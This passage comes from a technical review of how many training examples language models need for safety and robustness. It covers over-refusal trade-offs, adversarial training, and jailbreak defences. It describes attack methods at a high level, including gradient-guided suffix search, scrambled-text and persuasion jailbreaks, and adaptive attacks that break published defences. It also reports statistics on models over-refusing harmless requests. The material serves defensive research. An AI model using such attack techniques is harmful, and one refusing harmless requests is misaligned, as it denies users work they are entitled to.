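The planner could have noticed that the unsafe rate was unlikely to keep falling so steeply. An exponent of 1.95 means that 1.4 times as much data halves the rate, while researchers have found much smaller exponents, from 0.07 to 0.35, for models trained from scratch.

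Adding a floor to the formula would not have helped, because the curve flattened just after the point where this pilot would have stopped. The first three results lie almost on a straight line, so the best-fitting floor is zero, the lowest possible rate. Even with a fourth measurement, at 1,200 examples, the forecast for the 0.70% target rises only to about 1,300 examples.

Over the same range, over-refusal rose only from 11.4% to 12.2%, while the unsafe rate fell by three-quarters. Adding safety data beyond the first 600 examples therefore seems to cause little extra over-refusal. The table starts at 600 examples, so it does not show how much over-refusal the first 600 caused.

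### Buying back the over-refusal

Li and colleagues then kept the harmful prompts at 1,200 and added harmless look-alikes with helpful answers.

| Harmless look-alikes added | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 600 | 1.45% | 4.0% |
| 800 | 1.45% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.10% | 2.8% |
| 1,200 | 1.10% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | 1.20% | 1.8% |

The first 600 look-alikes cut over-refusal by two-thirds but raised the unsafe rate somewhat. Using 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 look-alikes would keep the unsafe rate under a ceiling of 1.2% and over-refusal under a ceiling of 2%, but none of the tested amounts of harmful prompts alone would meet both limits. This is the clearest evidence that a safety plan needs a separate count for each kind of data.

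The balance between harmful prompts and look-alikes also matters on the public tests. With 2,400 harmful prompts chosen in the same way and no look-alikes, the Llama model's average unsafe rate was 2.1% and its over-refusal rate was 56.5%. With 2,400 look-alikes and no harmful prompts, the rates were 27.4% and 18.1%. With the mixed set, they were 4.4% and 27.7%.

Those public results are far worse than the 1.1% and 1.4% that the same mixture got on Li and colleagues' own test prompts. The final fine-tune used a higher learning rate, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. But the test prompts in the tables above came from the same sources as the training data. A pilot that tests only on such prompts will probably make both ceilings look easier to meet than they are.

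Rewriting the safe answers can also reduce over-refusal without extra prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a standard opening, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the explanation that follows. They fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions, changing only the safe answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

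| Safe answers in the training data | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal and explanation | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| Standard refusal only | 3% | 2% | 52% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 6% | 29% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 20% |

Removing the standard refusal halved over-refusal on XSTest, and making the explanation specific reduced it further. Kim and Kim argue that a repeated opening teaches the model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of a request. Their results fit that account, though Lu and colleagues' finding suggests that standard refusals are not the only cause of over-refusal. However, the models also answered a few more harmful requests after the change. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety sets.

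In Kim and Kim's experiment, over-refusal was already 61% with 256 safety examples, while Bianchi's team saw it pass 50% only with 2,000, on an early version of the same test. Safety examples made up 20% of Kim and Kim's data, which may partly explain the difference. The models and judging rules also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, planners can't assume that a small safety set will prevent over-refusal.

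### Choosing examples instead of adding them

If many safety examples teach a model the same thing, a developer could save money by labelling only the useful ones. Li and colleagues tested this by choosing 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Core in five ways. The averages below cover the same six safety tests as before.

| How they chose the 1,200 prompts | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Fewest safety features | 13.2% |
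| At random | 13.1% |
| Typical prompts from clusters of similar meaning | 12.2% |
| Most new safety features | 10.9% |
| Most new safety features per word | 8.9% |

Choosing prompts by features per word cut the unsafe rate by about a third compared with a random sample. Li and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage of risks. But the prompts with the fewest safety features did no worse on average than random ones, which is hard to explain if coverage is the only cause.

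The team also picked gentle training settings for this test because they made differences between data sets easy to see. Under the stronger settings of the main comparison, 2,400 random examples from the same source brought the rate down to 3.1%. Good selection may matter less with more examples and stronger training.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) selected data by looking for suppressed refusals. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They used a small classifier to estimate, from the models' internal activity at each step, how likely the models were to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, this estimate was high for most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer.

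For each training prompt, Yin and colleagues calculated how far the estimate dropped from its highest point during the reasoning to its final value. They then fine-tuned two models on the 700 prompts with the largest drops, out of about 40,000 from WildJailbreak. The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model first, then the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
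|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| 700 prompts with the largest drops | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |
| 5,600 prompts chosen by a judge model | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |

Yin and colleagues call the results for 700 and 40,000 examples comparable. They are comparable as reductions from the starting rates, since 700 examples removed at least two-thirds of the successful attacks in every column. But two to six times as many attacks still succeeded as with the full set, so the results are not comparable under a strict ceiling. If the ceiling were 2.5%, the full set would pass in every column and the 700 examples in none. The comparison also has no random sample of 700, so it does not show how much of the gain came from selecting the examples carefully.

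Both selection methods need only the prompts and a model to run them through. A developer could therefore collect many cheap prompts, choose among them, and pay people to write answers only for the chosen ones. This reduces the number of answers to pay for, but not the cost of finding varied prompts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent and test training methods for ten problems, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and 1,449 of their write-ups gave a training-set size. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and was 900 for jailbreaks.

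For seven of the ten problems, including jailbreaks, the size of the training set had almost no relation to the score, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11. The correlation was 0.64 for power seeking, where the best tenth of methods used 530 examples on average and the worst tenth used 286. It was 0.66 for hallucination, but the best methods used only about 4% more data than the worst. For reward hacking it was 0.44, based on just 34 methods.

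These results suggest that, at this scale, a developer may gain more by trying different methods than by enlarging the data set. The correlations do not show that extra data is useless, because the methods also differed in their objectives, filters and settings, as Chen and colleagues point out. Each method also had only about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, which kept the training sets small and similar in size.

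One of their experiments on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. Agents that could build any data but had to use ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score. The agents closed 18.7% when they could also add a penalty that kept the model close to a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions on the method. The experiment covered one problem on one small model, with a single run for each condition.

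Chen and colleagues also had an agent write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's language model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a simulated audit of ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. The early version had already been trained on some alignment data, so the 2,400 examples are only part of what it needed to reach that score.

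### Does fine-tuning teach safety or activate it?

One explanation for these small numbers is that earlier training has already taught a model which requests are harmful, and fine-tuning only gets it to act on that knowledge. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on 10 or about 1,000 examples from each of three safety sets. The unsafe rates below are averages over three tests.

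| Safety set | Examples | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 10.2% | 48.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 1.8% | 69.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 11.6% | 56.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 1.6% | 18.8% |

Ten examples are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful, so it must already have learned much of that. Yin and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They identified the attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that most suppressed refusal. Switching off these heads, about 3% of the total, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% without any safety examples.

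Bianchi and colleagues saw a simpler sign of the same thing in 2023. Even without safety data, their model usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it still complied when told to write an argument for the claim.

However, the 10-example result may partly reflect the model's earlier training. Its developers built s1.1-7B from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave safe answers 82.8% of the time on the same three tests. Training for reasoning seems to have weakened the model's existing tendency to refuse. Restoring that tendency is probably easier than creating it, as with the damaged models that researchers repaired with a single refusal. A planner who starts from a base model without safety training should not assume that 10 examples will be enough.

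The over-refusal results show the limits of the activation account more clearly. After training on 10 examples, the model refused 48% to 70% of the harmless prompts on XSTest. With R1-ACT, over-refusal fell from 56% with 10 examples to 19% with the full set. The 10 examples were all harmful prompts, whereas the full set also taught the model to consider whether a request is harmful before answering. With DirectRefusal, which pairs prompts with a fixed refusal, 100 times as much data did not reduce over-refusal.

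More data did not always make the model safer. On BeaverTails, a separate safety test, the model gave harmful answers to 28.8% of prompts after fine-tuning on 10 examples from R1-ACT and to 40.0% after fine-tuning on 959.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the source of the examples mattered more than anything else. If fine-tuning only activated existing knowledge, the source should hardly matter once there are enough examples. Activation therefore explains well why a model starts refusing after so few examples, but it is a poor guide to how much data the model needs to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Telling them apart depends on whether the examples cover the difficult cases of both kinds.

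Extra refusal examples can also damage other abilities. As Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples, the model's reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They suspected that the examples differed too much from the model's own style, so they had the model rewrite the answers in its own words. After training on the full rewritten set, the model averaged 48.7% accuracy on four reasoning tests, compared with 18.5% with the original answers and 57.8% before safety training. Its unsafe rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.5% with the original answers.

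Over-refusal also limited the methods that automated researchers could use. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests than before. The best method that passed scored 21.6 on a combined measure of ten safety problems, while the best rejected method scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had increased over-refusal.

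## How many adversarial examples make a model robust

Li and colleagues used a fixed set of 2,400 safety examples throughout training. In adversarial training, developers instead collect new examples as the model changes. They attack the model, train it on its failures and then attack the improved version. The number of examples needed depends on the attacks the model must withstand and how much effort goes into each one.

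### A training set that changes with the model

Adversarial training is a loop:

1. Take some ordinary examples and search for altered versions that make the current model fail.
2. Add the altered inputs, with the correct responses, to a pool.
3. Train the model on a mixture from the pool and the ordinary data.
4. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

Researchers write its goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\right],$$

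where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ is its loss on input $x$ with correct response $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations $\delta$ open to the attacker. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging alteration, and the outer minimum is the training.

The clinical formulas and the usual definition of a learning curve both assume that training examples are independent draws from one fixed population. In the loop, the original inputs can still be independent draws, but each alteration depends on the current model, and therefore on every example the model has already learned from. For example, the search might not have found a particular attack in round 10 if round 2 had gone differently.

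Pilot methods that work for ordinary data are less reliable for adversarial data. A planner can't estimate the effect of 500 adversarial examples by drawing 500 at random from a finished pool of 5,000, because the sample would include attacks on later, stronger versions of the model. The planner has to collect attacks and retrain the model in rounds, testing it after each one. Those tests need new attacks on the current model, since earlier attacks would mostly show that the model had learned to resist those attacks.

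### Why robustness can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect a larger requirement. It constructs a simple classification problem in which one labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy but robust accuracy takes many more.

Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers. In the first class, each number has a mean of +1 or −1, following a fixed pattern $w$. In the second class, the signs of these means are flipped. Each number also has bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of $\tfrac12 d^{1/4}$, which is 5 when $d$ is 10,000. A simple classifier flips the signs of the labelled examples from the second class, averages them with those from the first to estimate $w$, and then checks whether a new input is closer to that estimate or its negative.

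With a single labelled example, $w$ is very noisy. The classifier still gets fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs wrong, because 10,000 weak clues add up to a strong one. Now let an attacker change each number by up to $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, a twentieth of the noise. The small changes add up too, and together they can move the classifier's score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

The noise raises the average size of the $w_i$ from 1 to about 4.1, so the attacker can move the score by about 10,200 points. This exceeds the average margin of 10,000, and the error rate rises to about 53%. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in $w$, so the attacker can move the score less. The table gives the number of labelled examples this classifier needs for an error rate below 1%.

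| Numbers per input, $d$ | Without an attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 | 15 |
| 100 million | 1 | 117 |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. They also proved that any learning method needs at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples on this problem, so no method can do much better.

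The gap depends on the kind of data. In the second problem, every number is either +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one training example, even under attack. A filter that decodes an encoded request before the model reads it might similarly reduce the amount of safety data needed, though this is an inference from a toy problem.

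Their experiments with real images showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, although it had learned to resist attacks on nearly all of its training images. On a much larger set of house-number photographs, ordinary accuracy levelled off with fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

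The theorem is good evidence that ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to how much data robustness requires. It does not establish how many times more data a language model would need to be robust, because an attacker who rewrites a prompt is not limited to small changes in a list of numbers.

### The plateau in image classification

Researchers on image classifiers then tried far more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, whose original training set has 50,000. They fitted the loss under attack with

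$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the floor. Both $B$ and $E$ depended on how realistic the generated images were, so better images could lower the floor as well as speed up progress towards it.

The best network from Bartoldson and colleagues classified 74% of attacked images correctly, 3 points above the previous record. Their fitted curves levelled off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

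In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fit, and more training data cannot fix a wrong label. Similarly, if an attack garbles a harmful request until it is no longer harmful, counting the model's answer as a failure puts an artificial floor under the attack success rate.

A later comparison also found that robustness improved slowly with more data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Each tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in attack success rate. At that rate, a 10-point reduction would take about 1,500 times as much data. The effect of data alone may be smaller, because models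 with more data also tended to be larger. These were mostly ordinary models without adversarial training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding examples chosen to expose a model's weaknesses.

### Five rounds of attacks on language classifiers

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion) into binary classifiers, then trained them adversarially. The tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two conversations with an assistant was less harmful.

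Each classifier first learned its task from 20,000 ordinary examples. The main attack used the classifier's gradients to search for a few meaningless words that would change its answer when added to the end of the text. Each round of adversarial training used 1,000 examples, of which only 200 were newly attacked and the rest came from earlier attacks and ordinary data.

| Round | New attacked examples | Attacked examples in training | Ordinary examples in training |
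|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,800 | 2,200 |

After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The first five rounds took 1,000, 2,800 or 5,000 examples, depending on what a planner counts. If each attack has to be found by an expensive search, 1,000 is the number to budget for. The examples need no new labels, because the added words don't change the correct answer.

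Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved as these classifiers became more robust. But the attack success rate counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. When picking the less harmful conversation, even the best models were right less than 75% of the time without any attack, so a 5% attack success rate would still leave more than a quarter of all inputs misclassified.

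### Fewer examples, more computing

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, partly because they often started out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so the larger models' advantage stayed about the same.

The training schedule may exaggerate larger models' apparent advantage. The search for attacks grew from 8 steps to 64 over each model's training, but the largest Pythia model had only 5 rounds and the smallest had 60. In the fifth round, the largest model trained on attacks from a search of more than 50 steps, while the smallest trained on attacks from a search of about 12. Some of the apparent saving in examples could therefore come from stronger attacks, which complicates using these data to relate model size to data needs, as a 2026 reanalysis does.

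Larger models still needed more compute. The compute needed to pass a text through a model grows with its number of parameters, and the largest Pythia classifier had about 1,500 times as many as the smallest. Even if it needed only a twelfth of the rounds, its training would take more than 100 times as much compute if each round processed the same amount of text. Searching for an attack also means running the model many times, so a larger model needs more compute both to produce each example and to train on it.

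### When defence carries over to another attack

A developer can't train on every attack, so Howe and colleagues tested their classifiers against attacks that differed from the training attack in strength, method or position.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | The same search with twice as many steps | Robustness carried over at every model size |
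| Gradient-guided search | A weaker search that does not use gradients | Robustness carried over at every model size |
| Gradient-guided search | The same search, with words inserted 90% of the way through the text | Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Gradient-guided search | The same search, with words inserted at the start | No model size was reliably robust |
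| Random words | Gradient-guided search | Success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less |

Moving the added words from the end of the text to the start defeated most of the protection gained from training, though that test used only one seed. A person would see the two attacks as almost identical. The model had apparently learned something specific about odd words at the end, so a planner who tested only that position would have wrongly concluded that there was enough data.

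Image models show similarly uneven transfer. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs covered by coloured geometric patterns. The networks then handled new arrangements of shapes but not new colours.

### Why an attacker gains when both sides double their computing

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing used for adversarial training, $C_d$, with the computing an attacker needs per input, $C_a$, to succeed 2% of the time. On logarithmic scales, the relation was roughly a straight line, so

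$$C_a \propto C_d^{\,s},$$

and the slope $s$ was below 1 for every model size.

With a made-up slope of 0.7, a defender who doubles $C_d$ forces the attacker to use only $2^{0.7}$, or 1.62, times as much compute to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also doubles their compute has 23% more than they need. After ten doublings on each side, the attacker has eight times as much as they need. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender would have to use about 2.7 times as much.

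The slope describes proportional growth and leaves out the starting amounts. A defender trains the model once, whereas an attacker has to run a new search for every input. Over five rounds on the largest Pythia model, the defender's searches took as many steps as a few hundred of the attacks used in the final test. Having to repeat the attack for each input gives the defender little protection against someone who needs only one success, but it could discourage someone who wants thousands of spam emails to get through.

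Attackers also needed more compute to break larger models for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that is an extrapolation from adversarially trained models of at most 11.6 billion parameters.

### From small classifiers to assistants

These results apply most directly to the classifiers that screen prompts before an assistant answers. A screening classifier also makes a yes/no decision, and an attacker succeeds by reversing it.

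An assistant is harder to defend and to measure. It can fail in many ways, such as by partly helping with a harmful request, and a judge has to decide which answers count as failures. Attackers can also spread a request over several turns. Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests and found the larger ones more robust, but they did not train those models adversarially, so their study does not show how many adversarial examples an assistant needs.

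*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training an assistant can have opposite effects on different attacks. It compared the chat model Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. These are the attack success rates within ten tries.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 36% | 67% |
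| Rewriting by another language model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would conclude that the extra training had helped, even though the gradient-guided search's success rate nearly doubled. Later training can also undo earlier gains. With Tulu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter assistant, template attacks succeeded 50% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 90% after two further training stages. An estimate of how many adversarial examples a model needs may therefore not hold after further training.

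### A few examples of an attack already seen

Defending against known attacks takes much less data. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who waits for a new attack to appear and then tries to block all similar attacks. The researchers used six kinds of jailbreak and gave the defender as few as one successful example of each. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per kind to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned an input classifier on the results and on harmless prompts.

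After the defender had seen one example of each kind of attack, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the defender had not seen, such as the same trick with a different encoding. Refusals of ordinary user prompts hardly increased.

"One example" understates the training data, since the method also made 1,000 attempts to generate more examples for each of six kinds of jailbreak. Without the generated examples, the average success rate of familiar attacks and their variants was 12%. With all 1,000 attempts per kind, it was about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size in both cases by repeating examples, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. For a planner, the scarce data is therefore the first example of a new attack, since most of the rest can be generated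 automatically.

The researchers also chose the variants themselves. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks around it. The developer also has to notice the first successful attacks, so the approach suits harms that build up over many conversations better than harms a single answer could cause.

Even for known attacks, more examples soon stop helping. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested the clinical formula, found evidence of this in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Their method, RASA, retrains the experts that successful jailbreaks activate most. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available attack samples worked about as well as training on all of them.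 The paper gives only these fractions, so they can't be used to work out how many examples to order.

Adding another kind of attack made a much larger difference. The table shows how often one of the models, OLMoE, responded safely to three kinds of jailbreak after RASA training.

| Training attacks | Scrambled text | Nested stories | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 10% | 24% |
| Scrambled text | 100% | 18% | 20% |
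| Nested stories | 38% | 100% | 16% |
| Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Training on one kind of attack almost completely stopped that kind of attack but usually did little against the other two. A learning curve measured only on scrambled text would have reached its ceiling while four out of five attacks of the other kinds still succeeded.

Good transfer can be misleading too. Fine-tuning all of OLMoE's weights on scrambled-text attacks alone made the model respond safely to at least 98% of the other two kinds of attack. But it refused 72% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, compared with 12% after RASA training on the same attacks, and its accuracy on school maths problems was 19% instead of 66%. A test of transfer therefore also needs a limit on over-refusal.

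RASA was much weaker against attackers who adapted during a conversation. OLMoE responded safely to only 20% of these attacks, and a version of RASA designed for conversations raised that to 45–55%.

### The attacker's budget belongs in the target

Published results against fixed attacks can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study of 12 recent defences whose developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

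Testing with too weak an attack has a similar effect. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a document-search model before and after adversarial training. The training seemed to reduce attack success considerably when the attack could try up to about 8,000 altered texts, but the reduction was much smaller when it could try up to about 131,000. Both tests used the same model and training data, so a planner relying on the smaller search would have underestimated how much data the model needed.

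The number of tries is an incomplete measure of effort, because some attacks use far more computing per try. For the final version of Tulu 3, Ehghaghi and colleagues calculated how much computing each attack used to reach a 50% success rate. The gradient-guided search needed about 20 times as much as the ready-made templates. The researchers recommend plotting success against computing, so that different attacks can be compared on one scale. This measure still leaves out the human skill needed to invent a new attack, and a widely used assistant faces far more attempts than any test can include.

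A data requirement for robustness therefore has to name the attack $\mathcal{A}$ and its budget $B$, not just a number of tries. The ceiling $a^*$ on the attack success rate after training on $n$ examples becomes

$$\text{attack success}(n;\,\mathcal{A},B) \le a^*.$$

A few thousand training examples were enough to defend Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers against a fixed-length search for words to add to the end of an email. When the same search added words to the start, no amount of training the researchers tried was reliably enough.

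## How the data requirement changes with model size

Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones in Howe and colleagues' experiments. If the number of examples needed changes predictably with model size, a developer could reduce computing by running the pilot on a small model and scaling the result. On the same data, a 1-billion-parameter model takes about a seventieth of the computing of a 70-billion-parameter model.

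In Meta's 2024 tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model needed a higher share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model, and it was harder to keep both its unsafe-response and over-refusal rates low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes this to the larger model's better ability to tell adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Meta used different safety data mixes for different model sizes. The comparison suggests that smaller models need a higher share of safety data, but two sizes are far too few to show how that share changes with size.

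Bianchi and colleagues found very similar results for LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and for Falcon 7B. This barely conflicts with Meta's finding, because the models are so close in size. If the data requirement were inversely proportional to the square root of model size, the 13-billion-parameter model would need only 27% fewer examples than the 7-billion-parameter models. A difference that small would be hard to detect with the few data sizes the study tested.

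Research on ordinary fine-tuning gives a reason to expect a regular relationship. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) fitted the test loss on translation and summarisation tasks with

$$L(N,n) = \frac{A}{N^{u}\,n^{v}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of fine-tuning examples and $E$ the floor. Solving for the data needed to reach a loss $L^*$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{A}{L^*-E}\right)^{1/v} N^{-u/v},$$

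so the requirement falls as a power of model size. This holds only if the floor is the same at every size. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* also found that fine-tuning loss depends on a model's architecture, such as its number of layers, so a larger model from another family may not need less data. Neither work measured an unsafe rate.

### Counting examples and counting computing

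Canale measured the relationship more directly in two preregistered studies, which means that the analysis rules were fixed before the results came in. Let $B(N)$ be the effort that a given training method needs to bring a model with $N$ parameters to a fixed target. Canale's hypothesis is

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}.$$

Effort can be measured in training examples or in compute. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token, so $n$ examples of $T$ tokens each take about $6NTn$ operations. If the number of examples scales as $N^{s}$ and their length stays the same, compute scales as $N^{s+1}$.

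Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 examples. The table shows what different slopes would mean for a model 100 times as large.

| Slope in examples, $s$ | Examples needed | Computing, relative to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | The same |
| −0.5 | 100 | 10 times |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 times |

Canale compares effort with a computing budget that grows in proportion to $N$, and describes any exponent clearly below 1 as "scaling helps". A model can meet that description even if its safety training takes more computing than a smaller model's, as in the second row. The slope in examples is more useful for a developer who mainly pays for labels.

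### Adversarial training on eight model sizes

The first study reanalyses the public training records of Howe and colleagues. The main analysis covers Pythia spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two seeds per size. To succeed, a classifier had to hold the attack success rate of a 128-step gradient-guided search to at most 10% at two consecutive checkpoints. It also had to keep its ordinary accuracy within 2 points of the starting value. All 16 runs succeeded.

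The compute needed grew with model size as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), while the number of examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$ (−0.52 to −0.31). According to the fitted curves, the largest classifier needs about 33 times as much compute as the smallest but only a twelfth as many examples.

Canale also fitted the curve without the largest size and checked whether it predicted how much compute that size needed. Both runs fell within the 95% prediction interval. Planners need this kind of test, but this one was a short extrapolation because the largest classifier was only about twice the size of the next one.

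The main weakness of this evidence is that the training schedule varied with model size, which may exaggerate the saving in examples. The four smallest classifiers shared a schedule, but their computing exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the varying schedule exaggerated the saving.

Changing the training attack mattered more than model size. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random-word attacks instead of the gradient-guided search, no classifier of any size reached the target when tested against the gradient-guided search. The lowest attack success rates were 15% to 35%, depending on the task and model. There is no useful exponent to estimate in that case, and a pilot that trained small models on the random-word attack could not have produced a data budget for a large one.

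### Correcting answers in Qwen2.5

For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 base models at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. All sizes used the same recipe: a rank-16 adapter on frozen weights stored at 4-bit precision, a constant learning rate, batches of 32 examples and one pass through the data. Each size had three seeds, except 72B, which had one.

Three of the corrections used questions with two possible answers:

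- For truthfulness, the model learned to choose true answers over common falsehoods. The test questions came from different categories.
- For stated dispositions, it learned to reject risky answers, such as wanting to run its own small country.
- For sycophancy, it read a user's opinion before the question and learned to give the answer it had given without that opinion.

Canale tested each model after 32, 64, 128 examples and so on. A run's data requirement was the number of examples at which it first met the target, provided it also met the target at the next checkpoint. MMLU accuracy also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value, so a model could not pass by losing its general knowledge. For sycophancy, the model had to choose answer "(A)" between 30% and 70% of the time, which ruled out models that always gave the same letter.

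The table converts Canale's computing exponents to slopes in examples. The intervals are 99% intervals because the study ran five analyses.

| Behaviour | Rate before training, 0.5B to 72B | Target | Slope in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | 10% | −1.05 (−1.58 to −0.67) |
| Risky dispositions | 37% to 48%, no clear trend | 5% | −0.52 (−0.70 to −0.35) |
| Agreement with the user's opinion | Rose from 61% to 96% | 55% | −0.11 (−0.48 to 0.27) |

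Doubling the model's size roughly halved the number of examples needed to correct false answers and cut the number needed for risky dispositions by 30%. The effect for sycophancy is unclear because the interval includes both a decrease and an increase in the number needed.

How often a model agreed with users before training was a poor guide to how much data it needed. Larger models agreed far more often but showed no clear sign of needing more examples to stop. A developer who bought data in proportion to that initial rate could have bought too much for the largest model.

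None of these tests measures refusal of harmful requests, and two-choice questions cannot detect over-refusal. Canale tried a jailbreak test during development but dropped it before registering the study. Applying the slopes to a safety fine-tune is therefore an inference, and it is risky because the models may have partly learned the question format.

### Runs that never reach the target

The smallest Qwen2.5 model met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions, because its MMLU accuracy fell too far during training. The other five runs are right-censored, so they give only a lower bound on the data requirement.

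Canale fitted all the runs with a model that can use such bounds. It assumes that the logarithm of the requirement follows a straight line plus bell-curve noise:

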